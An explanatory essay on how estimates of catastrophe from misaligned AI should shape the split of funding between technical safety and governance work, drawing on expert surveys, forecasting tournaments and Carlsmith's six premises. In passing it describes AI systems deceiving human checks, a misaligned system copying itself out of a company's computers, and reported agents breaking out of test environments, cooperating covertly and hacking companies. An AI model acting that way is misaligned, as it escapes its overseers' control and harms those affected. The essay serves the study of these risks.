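# How the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI should affect the balance between technical safety and governance work

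## The choice between technical safety and governance work

Companies train general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind chatbots and coding assistants, by using software to adjust an enormous number of numerical settings until the systems' outputs score well. This training doesn't guarantee that a system will behave as its developers want in new situations. It can produce a misaligned system, which pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Some researchers fear that misaligned systems far more capable than people could bring about an AI takeover, gaining lasting control over humanity's future, whether or not people die. A takeover would probably be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects.

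Opinions vary widely on how likely catastrophe from misaligned AI is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes some specialists who consider such outcomes implausible and others who consider human extinction plausible. Many people give their view as a single number, p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People use the term for different events, so two people who both say 10% may not agree about much.

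Technical safety work and governance work both aim to reduce the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI. Technical safety work is research and engineering that make AI systems behave as intended or show whether they do. Governance work deals with the laws, standards, agreements, institutions and company decisions that determine how people build and use AI. Money and skilled staff are scarce, so funders, governments and researchers have to choose between the two. A foundation with another million dollars can pay for a year of laboratory research or for a team that drafts safety rules. A government can enlarge its AI testing institute or hire negotiators, and a young researcher has to decide which kind of work to pursue. Each wants to know where additional money or labor would reduce the risk most.

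### Misalignment, misuse and accidents

AI can do great harm without being misaligned. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind classifies severe harms by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user has bad intent, as when a hacker directs an AI system to attack critical infrastructure against the developer's wishes. Misuse already happens. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio pointed to cyberattacks in late 2025 in which a group, allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

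In misalignment, an AI system causes harm that nobody asked for. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers pass human checks even though it has the information that they are wrong. An accident, which they call a mistake, involves no hostile aim. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might not detect that a transmission line needs maintenance, overload it and cause a blackout. More capability would help here, because a better-informed agent would not overload the line, but a misaligned system could use the extra capability to pursue the wrong aim more effectively.

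Researchers have produced misalignment in small experiments, and Bengio and colleagues describe two routes to it. First, developers may reward an imperfect proxy for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, a system may generalize wrongly from sound training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Neither fault is dangerous at that scale. Bengio and colleagues argue that people would permanently lose control only if a system could also undermine human control, tended to use that ability harmfully, and was deployed in a way that gave it the opportunity.

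The distinction between misalignment and misuse affects where money should go, because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. The worry is that a system that faithfully does what its user wants will also obey a user who wants something terrible. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, and they call good governance essential to containing the risk of misuse. A donor who counts only takeover by misaligned systems will therefore tend to rate alignment research more highly than a donor who counts every AI catastrophe. Cases that involve both misalignment and misuse are harder to classify. Shah and colleagues, for example, imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help copy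 it out of the company's computers.

### What the two kinds of work include

In technical safety, researchers working on scalable oversight use AI to help people supervise other AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful to check by hand. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal components for signs of trouble. AI control researchers plan for the possibility that alignment has failed, so they restrict and monitor what the model can do, much as a bank's security staff might guard against a dishonest employee. Others run evaluations, which systematically test a system's abilities and behaviour.

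Governance work today includes the safety frameworks in which companies say what precautions they will take once their models reach certain levels of ability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Governance work also includes the European Union's non-binding Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and the diplomacy that might one day produce a treaty. Governments also intervene in particular releases. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities.

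Much useful work doesn't fit neatly into either technical safety or governance. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, illustrates this in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). He distinguishes between building the first powerful systems that are safe and stopping anyone from deploying dangerous ones after that. He proposes four lines of effort.

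| Line of effort | What some success could bring | What great success could bring | Common objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Training feedback so accurate that a system gains little by deceiving its supervisors | A cheap method that still works on systems far beyond human ability | AI may outgrow its supervisors before they have safe systems of roughly human level to help them |
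| Standards and monitoring | Leading companies volunteer to hold back any system able to copy itself and survive unaided, until they can show strong security and alignment | Governments adopt the standard, along with its auditors, and enforce it abroad | Companies will game the standard, or careless companies will overtake careful ones |
| A successful, careful AI company | Income for safety work, and good practices for rivals to copy | A lead of several months to spend on automated safety research | Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company's leaders deserve trust |
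| Information security | Foreign spies find a powerful model difficult to steal | An environment that can contain a misaligned system more capable than people | Theft is unstoppable, or companies can hire ordinary security staff without help |

Karnofsky calls this a playbook because he thinks humanity has a reasonable chance even if the field hardly grows, so each effort can improve the odds when the others go badly. People who expect near-certain failure by default reject that premise and want a plan in which several unlikely things all go right. If the efforts help independently, a funder can back whichever is cheapest to advance, but if all must succeed together, neglecting one can make spending on the rest worthless. Karnofsky has a personal interest in the careful AI company item, which he calls the trickiest, because his wife is co-founder and president of Anthropic and owns equity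 in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Only alignment research looks purely technical in this scheme, but it also benefits governance. Karnofsky thinks one convincing demonstration of a model that behaved perfectly under observation while looking for chances to misbehave in secret would greatly strengthen the case for standards. Standards also depend on people who can design the tests. For example, evaluating whether a model can copy itself to new computers is an engineering project, and it becomes part of governance when a company or regulator bases a decision on the result.

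The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, combined technical safety and governance work in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its staff agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reaching that judgement required both technical skill and an agreement under which Anthropic gave METR access to private data, kept the right to redact what METR published, and let METR disclose that it had made redactions.

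Verifying agreements also requires both technical and governance work. Two governments that promise to limit the size of their AI training runs will each want proof that the other is complying. Engineers have to build instruments that can supply this proof, and diplomats have to negotiate permission to install them in data centres. A funder could classify such a project as either kind of work, so its reported split between the two could change even if its spending did not. It is more informative to ask whether a project addresses a lack of knowledge about how to make or recognise a safe system, or a lack of rules and incentives to make people act on that knowledge.

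### AI in late 2026

The evidence in Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* ends in December 2025, and parts of it are already out of date. The report said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put the best model's limit at about 12 hours of human work, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, though this counts tasks the model completes only half the time. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced models that had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. AI models' judgement lags behind these abilities. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows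 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues also held that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently. That assessment looks less secure since agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, 2026).

### Why one probability does not settle the split

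The probability of catastrophe does not by itself determine the balance between technical safety and governance work. Someone could take a high probability as a reason for emergency laws, or as a sign that the technical problem is desperately hard and needs every available researcher. A low probability may seem to favor leaving the problem to engineers.

The choice between technical safety and governance work depends on how much each would reduce the risk. Let *p* be the probability of an AI takeover if everyone carries on as now. Suppose that one more unit of technical work would remove a share *t* of that risk, and one more unit of governance work a share *g*. The two reductions are *p* × *t* and *p* × *g*, so governance work is better whenever *g* exceeds *t*, whatever the value of *p*. Suppose, for illustration, that *t* is 0.1% and *g* is 0.2%. If *p* is 10%, the units remove 0.01 and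 0.02 percentage points of risk. If *p* is 50%, they remove 0.05 and 0.10. Both reductions are five times larger at the higher probability, which is a strong reason to spend more on AI risk as a whole, but a unit of governance work still removes twice as much risk as a unit of technical work.

The probability alters the split when the reason for a higher *p* also changes *t* or *g*. One person may estimate 30% because she doubts that anyone will learn to align powerful systems in time, while another may do so because he expects companies to skip safeguards that work. They should probably fund different things despite having the same estimate. A funder needs four other quantities to get from the probability to a decision.

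The choice between technical safety and governance work depends partly on how much effort each already receives, because that affects marginal value, the reduction in risk from one more unit of money or labour. If ten teams work on interpretability and one works on verification, a funder should compare what an eleventh interpretability team would add with what a second verification team would add. The ten teams' past successes matter only as evidence of what an eleventh would add.

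A funder also has to know what each kind of work can change, which the overall probability of catastrophe doesn't show. Conditional probabilities, which give the chance of an event if some condition holds, can help. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in three chance that no reliable safety method will be ready in time, and puts the chance of AI takeover at 50% if none is ready and 5% if one is. The overall chance of takeover is then 20%. Technical research can reduce the one in three. A government able to halt unsafe projects could reduce the 50%, and rules that make every developer use the method could reduce the 5%.

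The time available depends partly on takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far surpassing them. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems will automate research, producing more numerous and more efficient AI systems that automate still more research. Karnofsky allows that this transition could take "mere months". If it did, a law that takes two years to draft and pass, or a research programme that takes two years to produce its first usable method, would come too late unless work on it had started early. Shah and colleagues therefore favour safeguards that developers can add to existing training methods at short notice.

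What governments will do depends on political will, the amount of cost and delay that governments and companies will accept to reduce the risk. For example, a government might accept a three-month delay for safety testing but not a two-year pause. A three-month test would be useful to that government, but a year-long test would go unused. Campaigners could try to persuade the government to accept a longer delay, and engineers could try to shorten the test. Which of them should get the next grant depends on how much each could narrow the gap between the length of the test and the delay the government will accept, and on how much that would cost.

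## Getting a probability from expert surveys

Funders can find plenty of published estimates, but very few are of *p*, the probability of an AI takeover if everyone carries on as now. Before using an estimate, a funder has to know which event the forecaster meant, what would cause it, by what date, and how much safety effort the forecaster assumed. Differences on these points can change an estimate by more than the experts' real disagreements do.

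An estimate of the probability of catastrophe can differ several-fold depending on which event it covers. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people count only extinction in their p(doom), while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. If he is right, a 20% chance of takeover means a 5% chance of extinction by that route and a 15% chance that people survive without control of their future.

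Most surveys ask about AI in general, so their figures also cover terrorists who use AI to make weapons, wars that AI makes worse, and accidents. For example, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports that 40% of national security respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills ten million people or more by 2050. But when the same respondents were asked about threats to US national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries among their top three. Misuse presumably accounts for much of the 5%, so a donor deciding how much alignment research to fund should not use that figure as *p*.

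The probability of a catastrophe depends on the period it covers. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over a decade and 53% over 75 years, so two people who agree about the annual risk can give figures five times apart if one is thinking about 2036 and the other about 2100.

Forecasters seldom state how much safety effort they assume. One study by MIT and the University of Queensland, which Scribner charts, did ask experts to assume that AI development would stay on its current path. Without such an instruction, someone who expects governments to clamp down on AI after the first disaster will give a lower number than someone who expects them to do nothing. The lower number then depends on governance work that the funder may still be deciding whether to pay for.

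### What AI researchers answered in 2023

The best-known figure, a 5% chance of something like human extinction, comes from AI Impacts, a research group that first polled AI researchers in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the October 2023 round. The survey went to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part.

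All respondents were asked about the long run, assuming that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Later, each respondent received one of three more direct questions about extinction, assigned at random.

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
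|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, once high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

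The question about control comes closest to misalignment. Its median answer was 10%, twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one of the ways those advances could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, and the difference between their answers is smaller than it looks. Respondents favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as the share giving at least 10% passes one half. That share was 47% for the general question and 51% for the question about control, a difference that could be chance.

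Even so, the share should have fallen. Naming a mechanism may make people take a risk more seriously. Or most respondents may already have had loss of control in mind when they answered the broader question, in which case nearly all of their 5% reflects misalignment risk. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, though the difference matters to a funder interested in misalignment.

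Wording had larger effects elsewhere in the survey. When Grace and colleagues asked in how many years machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving, the combined answer was 17 years. When they asked how likely it was to arrive by particular future years, the combined answers reached 50% at 34 years. The answers about extinction varied less with wording, but none of the four extinction questions gave an example of a very small probability. In an earlier study, which Grace and colleagues cite as a caveat to their own results, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked, and were much lower when the question gave example odds of rare events. AI researchers know more mathematics than most graduates, but some may still have written "5%" to mean "small".

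Grace and colleagues answer that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures, the opposite of what one would expect if practice with small probabilities lowered people's estimates. This supports their answer only a little, because people who are already worried about AI risk also tend to think more about it, so the pattern could arise even if thinking didn't change anyone's estimate.

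Other answers bear more directly on misalignment. Grace and colleagues summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI would follow its instructions to the letter, even where they fail to capture what people want. Of the respondents who saw it, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents also judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance". So researchers tended to regard the problem as real and hard, but to doubt its most alarming consequence, that AI systems would seek power. A probability of catastrophe of several percent fits these answers better than one of 50%.

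### Whether those who answered represent the field

Critics objected to the survey as soon as the results appeared. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He had been invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. If many sceptics did the same, the survey's median estimate would be too high.

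Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Only about 15% of the people who saw the questions left without answering any, and about 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. The overall response rate, also 15%, is ordinary for a survey this large. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers were probably keener than others to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so safety researchers can't have been a large share. Respondents who had thought about these effects only "a little" or "very little" gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

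This is good evidence against a massive bias, but a modest one is harder to exclude and would still matter. On the question that everyone received, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to answer the survey as their colleagues, the true share would be half, and if the difference were any larger, the true median would be below 5%. The subgroup who had barely considered the subject is the best check, because concern about AI risk is unlikely to have led them to respond, but their estimates also rest on the least thought.

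Some of the other complaints are weaker. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that busy senior people ignore such emails, leaving junior people to answer the survey. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond and gave higher figures for extinction, so their lower response rate would have lowered the result. Mitchell also noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The survey data can't address that objection because AI Impacts didn't survey the people who attend them.

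Dietterich disliked being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The three extinction questions don't include that assumption, and their median answers are no lower. Expecting such machines is also not simply tied to pessimism. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in a University College London survey, researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than others to see more benefits than risks.

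Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the questions called for speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern at all. The survey refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, but it is far less useful for dividing a budget, because nobody can tell which route to catastrophe the respondents had in mind.

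People who quote the survey also have to choose between its mean and its median. On the question that everyone received, the median was 5% and the mean was 9%. The mean was higher because some respondents gave very high figures. It had been 14% a year earlier, while the median has been 5% since 2016. Suppose nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%. The median is 1% and the mean is almost 10%. A funder who thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right model of the world should use the mean, since there is then a one in ten chance that the pessimist is right. A funder who suspects that the pessimist answered carelessly or for effect will prefer the median. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, as some forecasters do, gives about 2% here. Quoting only one of these figures makes the choice for the reader, and none of them is the correct summary of expert opinion.

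AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said in its *FAQ* that the results would come soon, but it does not appear to have published them. The largest published set of probabilities from AI researchers therefore dates from October 2023, when the respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance of machine intelligence by 2047.

### Surveys of worries and policy preferences

Some later surveys appear to contradict the 5% figure. A UCL team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries in the summer of 2024. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the survey included an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and that the team concluded existential threats were not most researchers' main worry. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4%.

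These findings are mostly compatible. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well name disinformation as the main worry, since disinformation is already here. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years, more than for any other scenario, and the median estimate for extinction was 5%. Asking people to name their greatest worry shows how they rank their worries, and a small chance of an enormous loss can rank low but still deserve substantial funding.

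In a 2025 survey of AI experts on why they disagree about the risk, 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different aims will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. If they are less concerned because they don't know the arguments, surveys of the whole field understate how concerned informed researchers are. But experts who find the subject unconvincing also have little reason to learn its vocabulary, and a single survey can't show whether the unfamiliarity or the lack of concern came first.

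*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower rate while 39% chose a faster one. Opinion may well have shifted a lot in three years, but measuring the shift would require asking the same question of the same kind of sample.

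The November result is more useful for judging how much support a slowdown would have among researchers than for estimating *p*, because a preference for slowing down depends on more than the probability of takeover. Someone who puts takeover at 1% may favour a slowdown because the stakes are so high, while someone who puts it at 20% may oppose one because they believe it would let a careless rival take the lead.

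### The Persuasion Tournament and its short-run record

AI researchers know their subject, but few have any training in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 169 participants were AI researchers, other domain experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The organisers wanted to find out whether participants with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who were better at short-run questions tended to hold a particular view of long-run risk.

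Grace and colleagues cite the tournament's median probabilities that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters gave 0.38%, experts on nuclear and biological risks 2%, AI experts 3%, and experts on existential risk in general 4.75%. There were few AI experts, so the margin of error around their 3% is wide, from about 0.5% to 10%. The superforecasters' margin is much narrower, with an upper end of 0.75%.

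Superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates differ eightfold, and a funder would like to know which group to believe. By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and four of these concerned AI. Three were about how well language models would score on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on these four questions, and domain experts had given 24.6%. For the Olympiad question, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

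Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. But the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, and superforecasters came closer in some other areas. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters' habit of expecting less change than enthusiasts do made them more accurate on green technology and less accurate on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that a simple rule predicting no change was more accurate than the typical individual forecaster.

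The test results partly discredit the superforecasters' 0.38%. That estimate depends on at least two judgements, how soon very capable AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and the results bear only on the first. For example, a superforecaster could have reached 0.38% by giving a 20% chance to AI far beyond human ability by 2100, and a 1.9% chance of extinction if it came. Progress since 2022 might persuade her to raise the 20% to 95%. Her estimate for extinction would then be 1.8%, nearly five times her original figure but still below the AI experts' 3%. To raise it much further, she would have to decide that such AI is more dangerous than she had thought, and scores on mathematics tests give her little reason to do that.

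The organisers compared short-run accuracy with long-run estimates and found correlations close to zero, so picking out the best short-run forecasters would not give a funder a different estimate of extinction risk. But the test was weak, because most of the scored questions had nothing to do with AI, and accuracy varied so little between the groups that even a real connection would have been hard to detect.

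### The forecasting panel of May and June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Wave 9 of its questions, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, produced the most recent large set of catastrophe forecasts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* counts an event as a catastrophe if AI directly causes the deaths of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Today that would mean more than 800 million deaths.

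Panel members answered under different assumptions about how far AI advances by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The probabilities reported here are the median expert's.

| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
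| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Splitting the forecast by scenario improves on the older surveys because funders can explicitly apply their own view of the pace of AI, whereas the AI Impacts figures mix in every respondent's guess about timing. Someone who gives the two scenarios equal weight gets about 6% by 2100. The agents described in the previous section, which broke out of their test environments and hacked companies, are already hard to reconcile with the slow scenario. The rapid scenario is also hard to meet, because it includes physical work.

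The panel's estimates depend strongly on the threshold for harm. When the Institute asked instead about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert gave a probability of 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Most forecasters expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. A funder could therefore learn almost nothing about the probability of takeover from a headline about a "major AI harm event".

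The question about mass death does not isolate misalignment either. Experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on the same scale from any source at 15% by 2100 under rapid progress, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that to AI. Some who gave AI a high share said it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a disaster without AI is hard to imagine. On that view, a nuclear war started by a faulty AI warning system might count as an AI catastrophe, even though no AI system pursued an aim of its own.

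The panel's written reasons show that its forecasts rest partly on assumptions about safety effort. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity. The median expert's 10% estimate therefore includes some expectation that governments will act. This is consistent with the panel's forecast of a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict a model's initial release by 2030. The estimate would presumably be higher for a world in which "everyone carries on as now".

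### Individual estimates in September 2026

Wave 9 closed before a series of public warnings from people inside the leading AI companies. In early September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that researcher Jacob Coxon was leaving Anthropic because he believed it and OpenAI were racing to build systems that would be difficult or impossible to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, posted in support. Hubinger puts the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next decade at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*; Slashdot, *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'*, 2026, quoting the BBC for the time frame).

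According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Paul Christiano, co-author of an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

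These statements are hard to compare because they concern different events and periods. Hubinger estimated the chance that everyone dies by about 2036, while Christiano spoke of losing control, which need not kill anyone, over a much shorter period. Hubinger's figure is also strikingly high compared with the panel's. Hubinger gave 10% to the deaths of everyone by about 2036, while the median expert in Wave 9, even assuming rapid progress, gave 5% to the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2050.

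Hubinger and his colleagues may know things that the panel did not, because they work with their companies' models every day and the panel answered before that summer's break-ins. The IST survey also closed before the break-ins, and its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said she was sure that the incidents would have influenced its results. But these researchers are not a random sample. Journalists report on the people who speak out, and an engineer at the same company who puts the risk at 1% has little reason to post about it. The warnings show that well-informed people can hold estimates above 10%, but not how common such estimates are among their colleagues.

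Collecting more individual estimates would not help much, because they differ so widely. In Scribner's collection, the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told CNN in August that his own estimate was 10% to 20%, and added that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

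Hinton is right that no method supports these numbers in the way that mortality tables support life insurance prices. But a funder still has to guess at the probability, even without writing it down. Spending nothing on the problem makes sense only if the risk is tiny or nothing can reduce it, and the first of those is also a guess about the probability. Because the estimates are so imprecise, it would be foolish to move money when one goes from 12% to 15%.

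### Working out a range for misalignment alone

None of these sources gives the probability of takeover by misaligned AI, but a funder can convert their figures into one. The first task is to fix the target, for example takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. The conversion then takes two further quantities. Let *m* be the share of the surveyed risk that would come about through a misaligned takeover, and let *d* be the probability of the surveyed event if such a takeover happens. The chance that both the takeover and the surveyed event happen is *m* × P(surveyed event). It is also *d* × P(takeover). Setting these equal gives

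P(takeover) = P(surveyed event) × *m* ÷ *d*

The tournament's AI experts gave a 3% probability to extinction from any AI cause by 2100. If half of that risk runs through misaligned takeover (*m* = 0.5), the probability of extinction through takeover is 1.5%. Greenblatt's estimate gives a *d* of 0.25, so the probability of takeover itself is 1.5% / 0.25 = 6%.

For the panel's question about mass death, *d* should be higher than 0.25, because a takeover that doesn't cause extinction could still kill a tenth of humanity. The table below uses 0.5. In the AI Impacts questions, "permanent and severe disempowerment" covers takeover almost by definition, so *d* is 1. The question about inability to control AI specifies the cause, so *m* is also 1 there.

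| Starting figure | Surveyed risk | *m* | *d* | Misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| Tournament AI experts, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Wave 9 experts, deaths of over 10% of people by 2100, equal weight on slow and rapid progress | 6% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% |
| 2023 researcher survey, extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5% |
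| 2023 researcher survey, the same through inability to control AI, no date | 10% | 1 | 1 | 10% |

The result is a range of roughly 1% to 10%. The mean of the five rows is about 5%. That is adequate for a calculation that requires a single number, but it isn't reliable enough for more than that, because two of the rows come from the same survey and two from the same tournament.

The conversion narrows some disagreements and widens others. The AI experts' 3% in the tournament was half the panel's 6% before conversion, but the two agree after it. The gap between the last two rows grows from a factor of two to a factor of four, only because one question named the cause and the other left it to be assumed. If respondents to the broader question were thinking almost entirely of loss of control, its *m* should be close to 1, and its result would rise from 2.5% to about 5%.

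No survey has measured *m* or *d*, so it helps to vary both before relying on the answer. For the tournament's AI experts, the takeover probability is 0.8% with an *m* of 0.25 and a *d* of 0.9, and 12% with an *m* of 1 and a *d* of 0.25. Changing these two guesses moves the result about as much as replacing the superforecasters with the most worried group in the table. Dividing by *d* also uses one person's view of takeover to interpret another person's view of extinction. If the tournament's experts believed that takeover would nearly always be fatal, dividing their figure by 0.25 would give a much higher takeover probability than they had in mind.

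The same caution applies to warnings from people inside the companies. Hubinger's 10% probability of extinction within a decade converts to a 20% probability of takeover if *m* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.25. It stays at 10% if he attributes all of the risk to misaligned systems and thinks they would kill everyone. A funder who gives insiders substantial weight should extend the top of the range to about 20%, and higher if the risk continues after 2036.

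There is no good data for the remaining adjustment, which is for safety effort. Most of these forecasters presumably expected companies and governments to do something, so the range already reflects some response. A funder who wants the probability under present effort should favour the upper half of the range. Instead of adjusting other people's overall estimates, a funder could also estimate the probability of each step on the way to catastrophe and combine them, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has done.

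## Finding which part of the risk each kind of work can change

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimates how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. It divides the route to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability conditional on the earlier ones, so the product of all six is the probability of the whole sequence. The list is also useful for dividing a budget, because some premises depend mostly on what researchers discover and others on what companies and governments do.

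### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith did not discuss which interventions would help, so the last column of this table is an addition to his argument.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Work that could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can afford to build AI systems capable enough to be dangerous | 65% | 65% | Governance, by delaying them |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% | Mainly governance |
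| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look good enough to use | 40% | 21% | Mainly technical |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power that nobody meant them to have, and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Mainly governance |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Both |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Neither |

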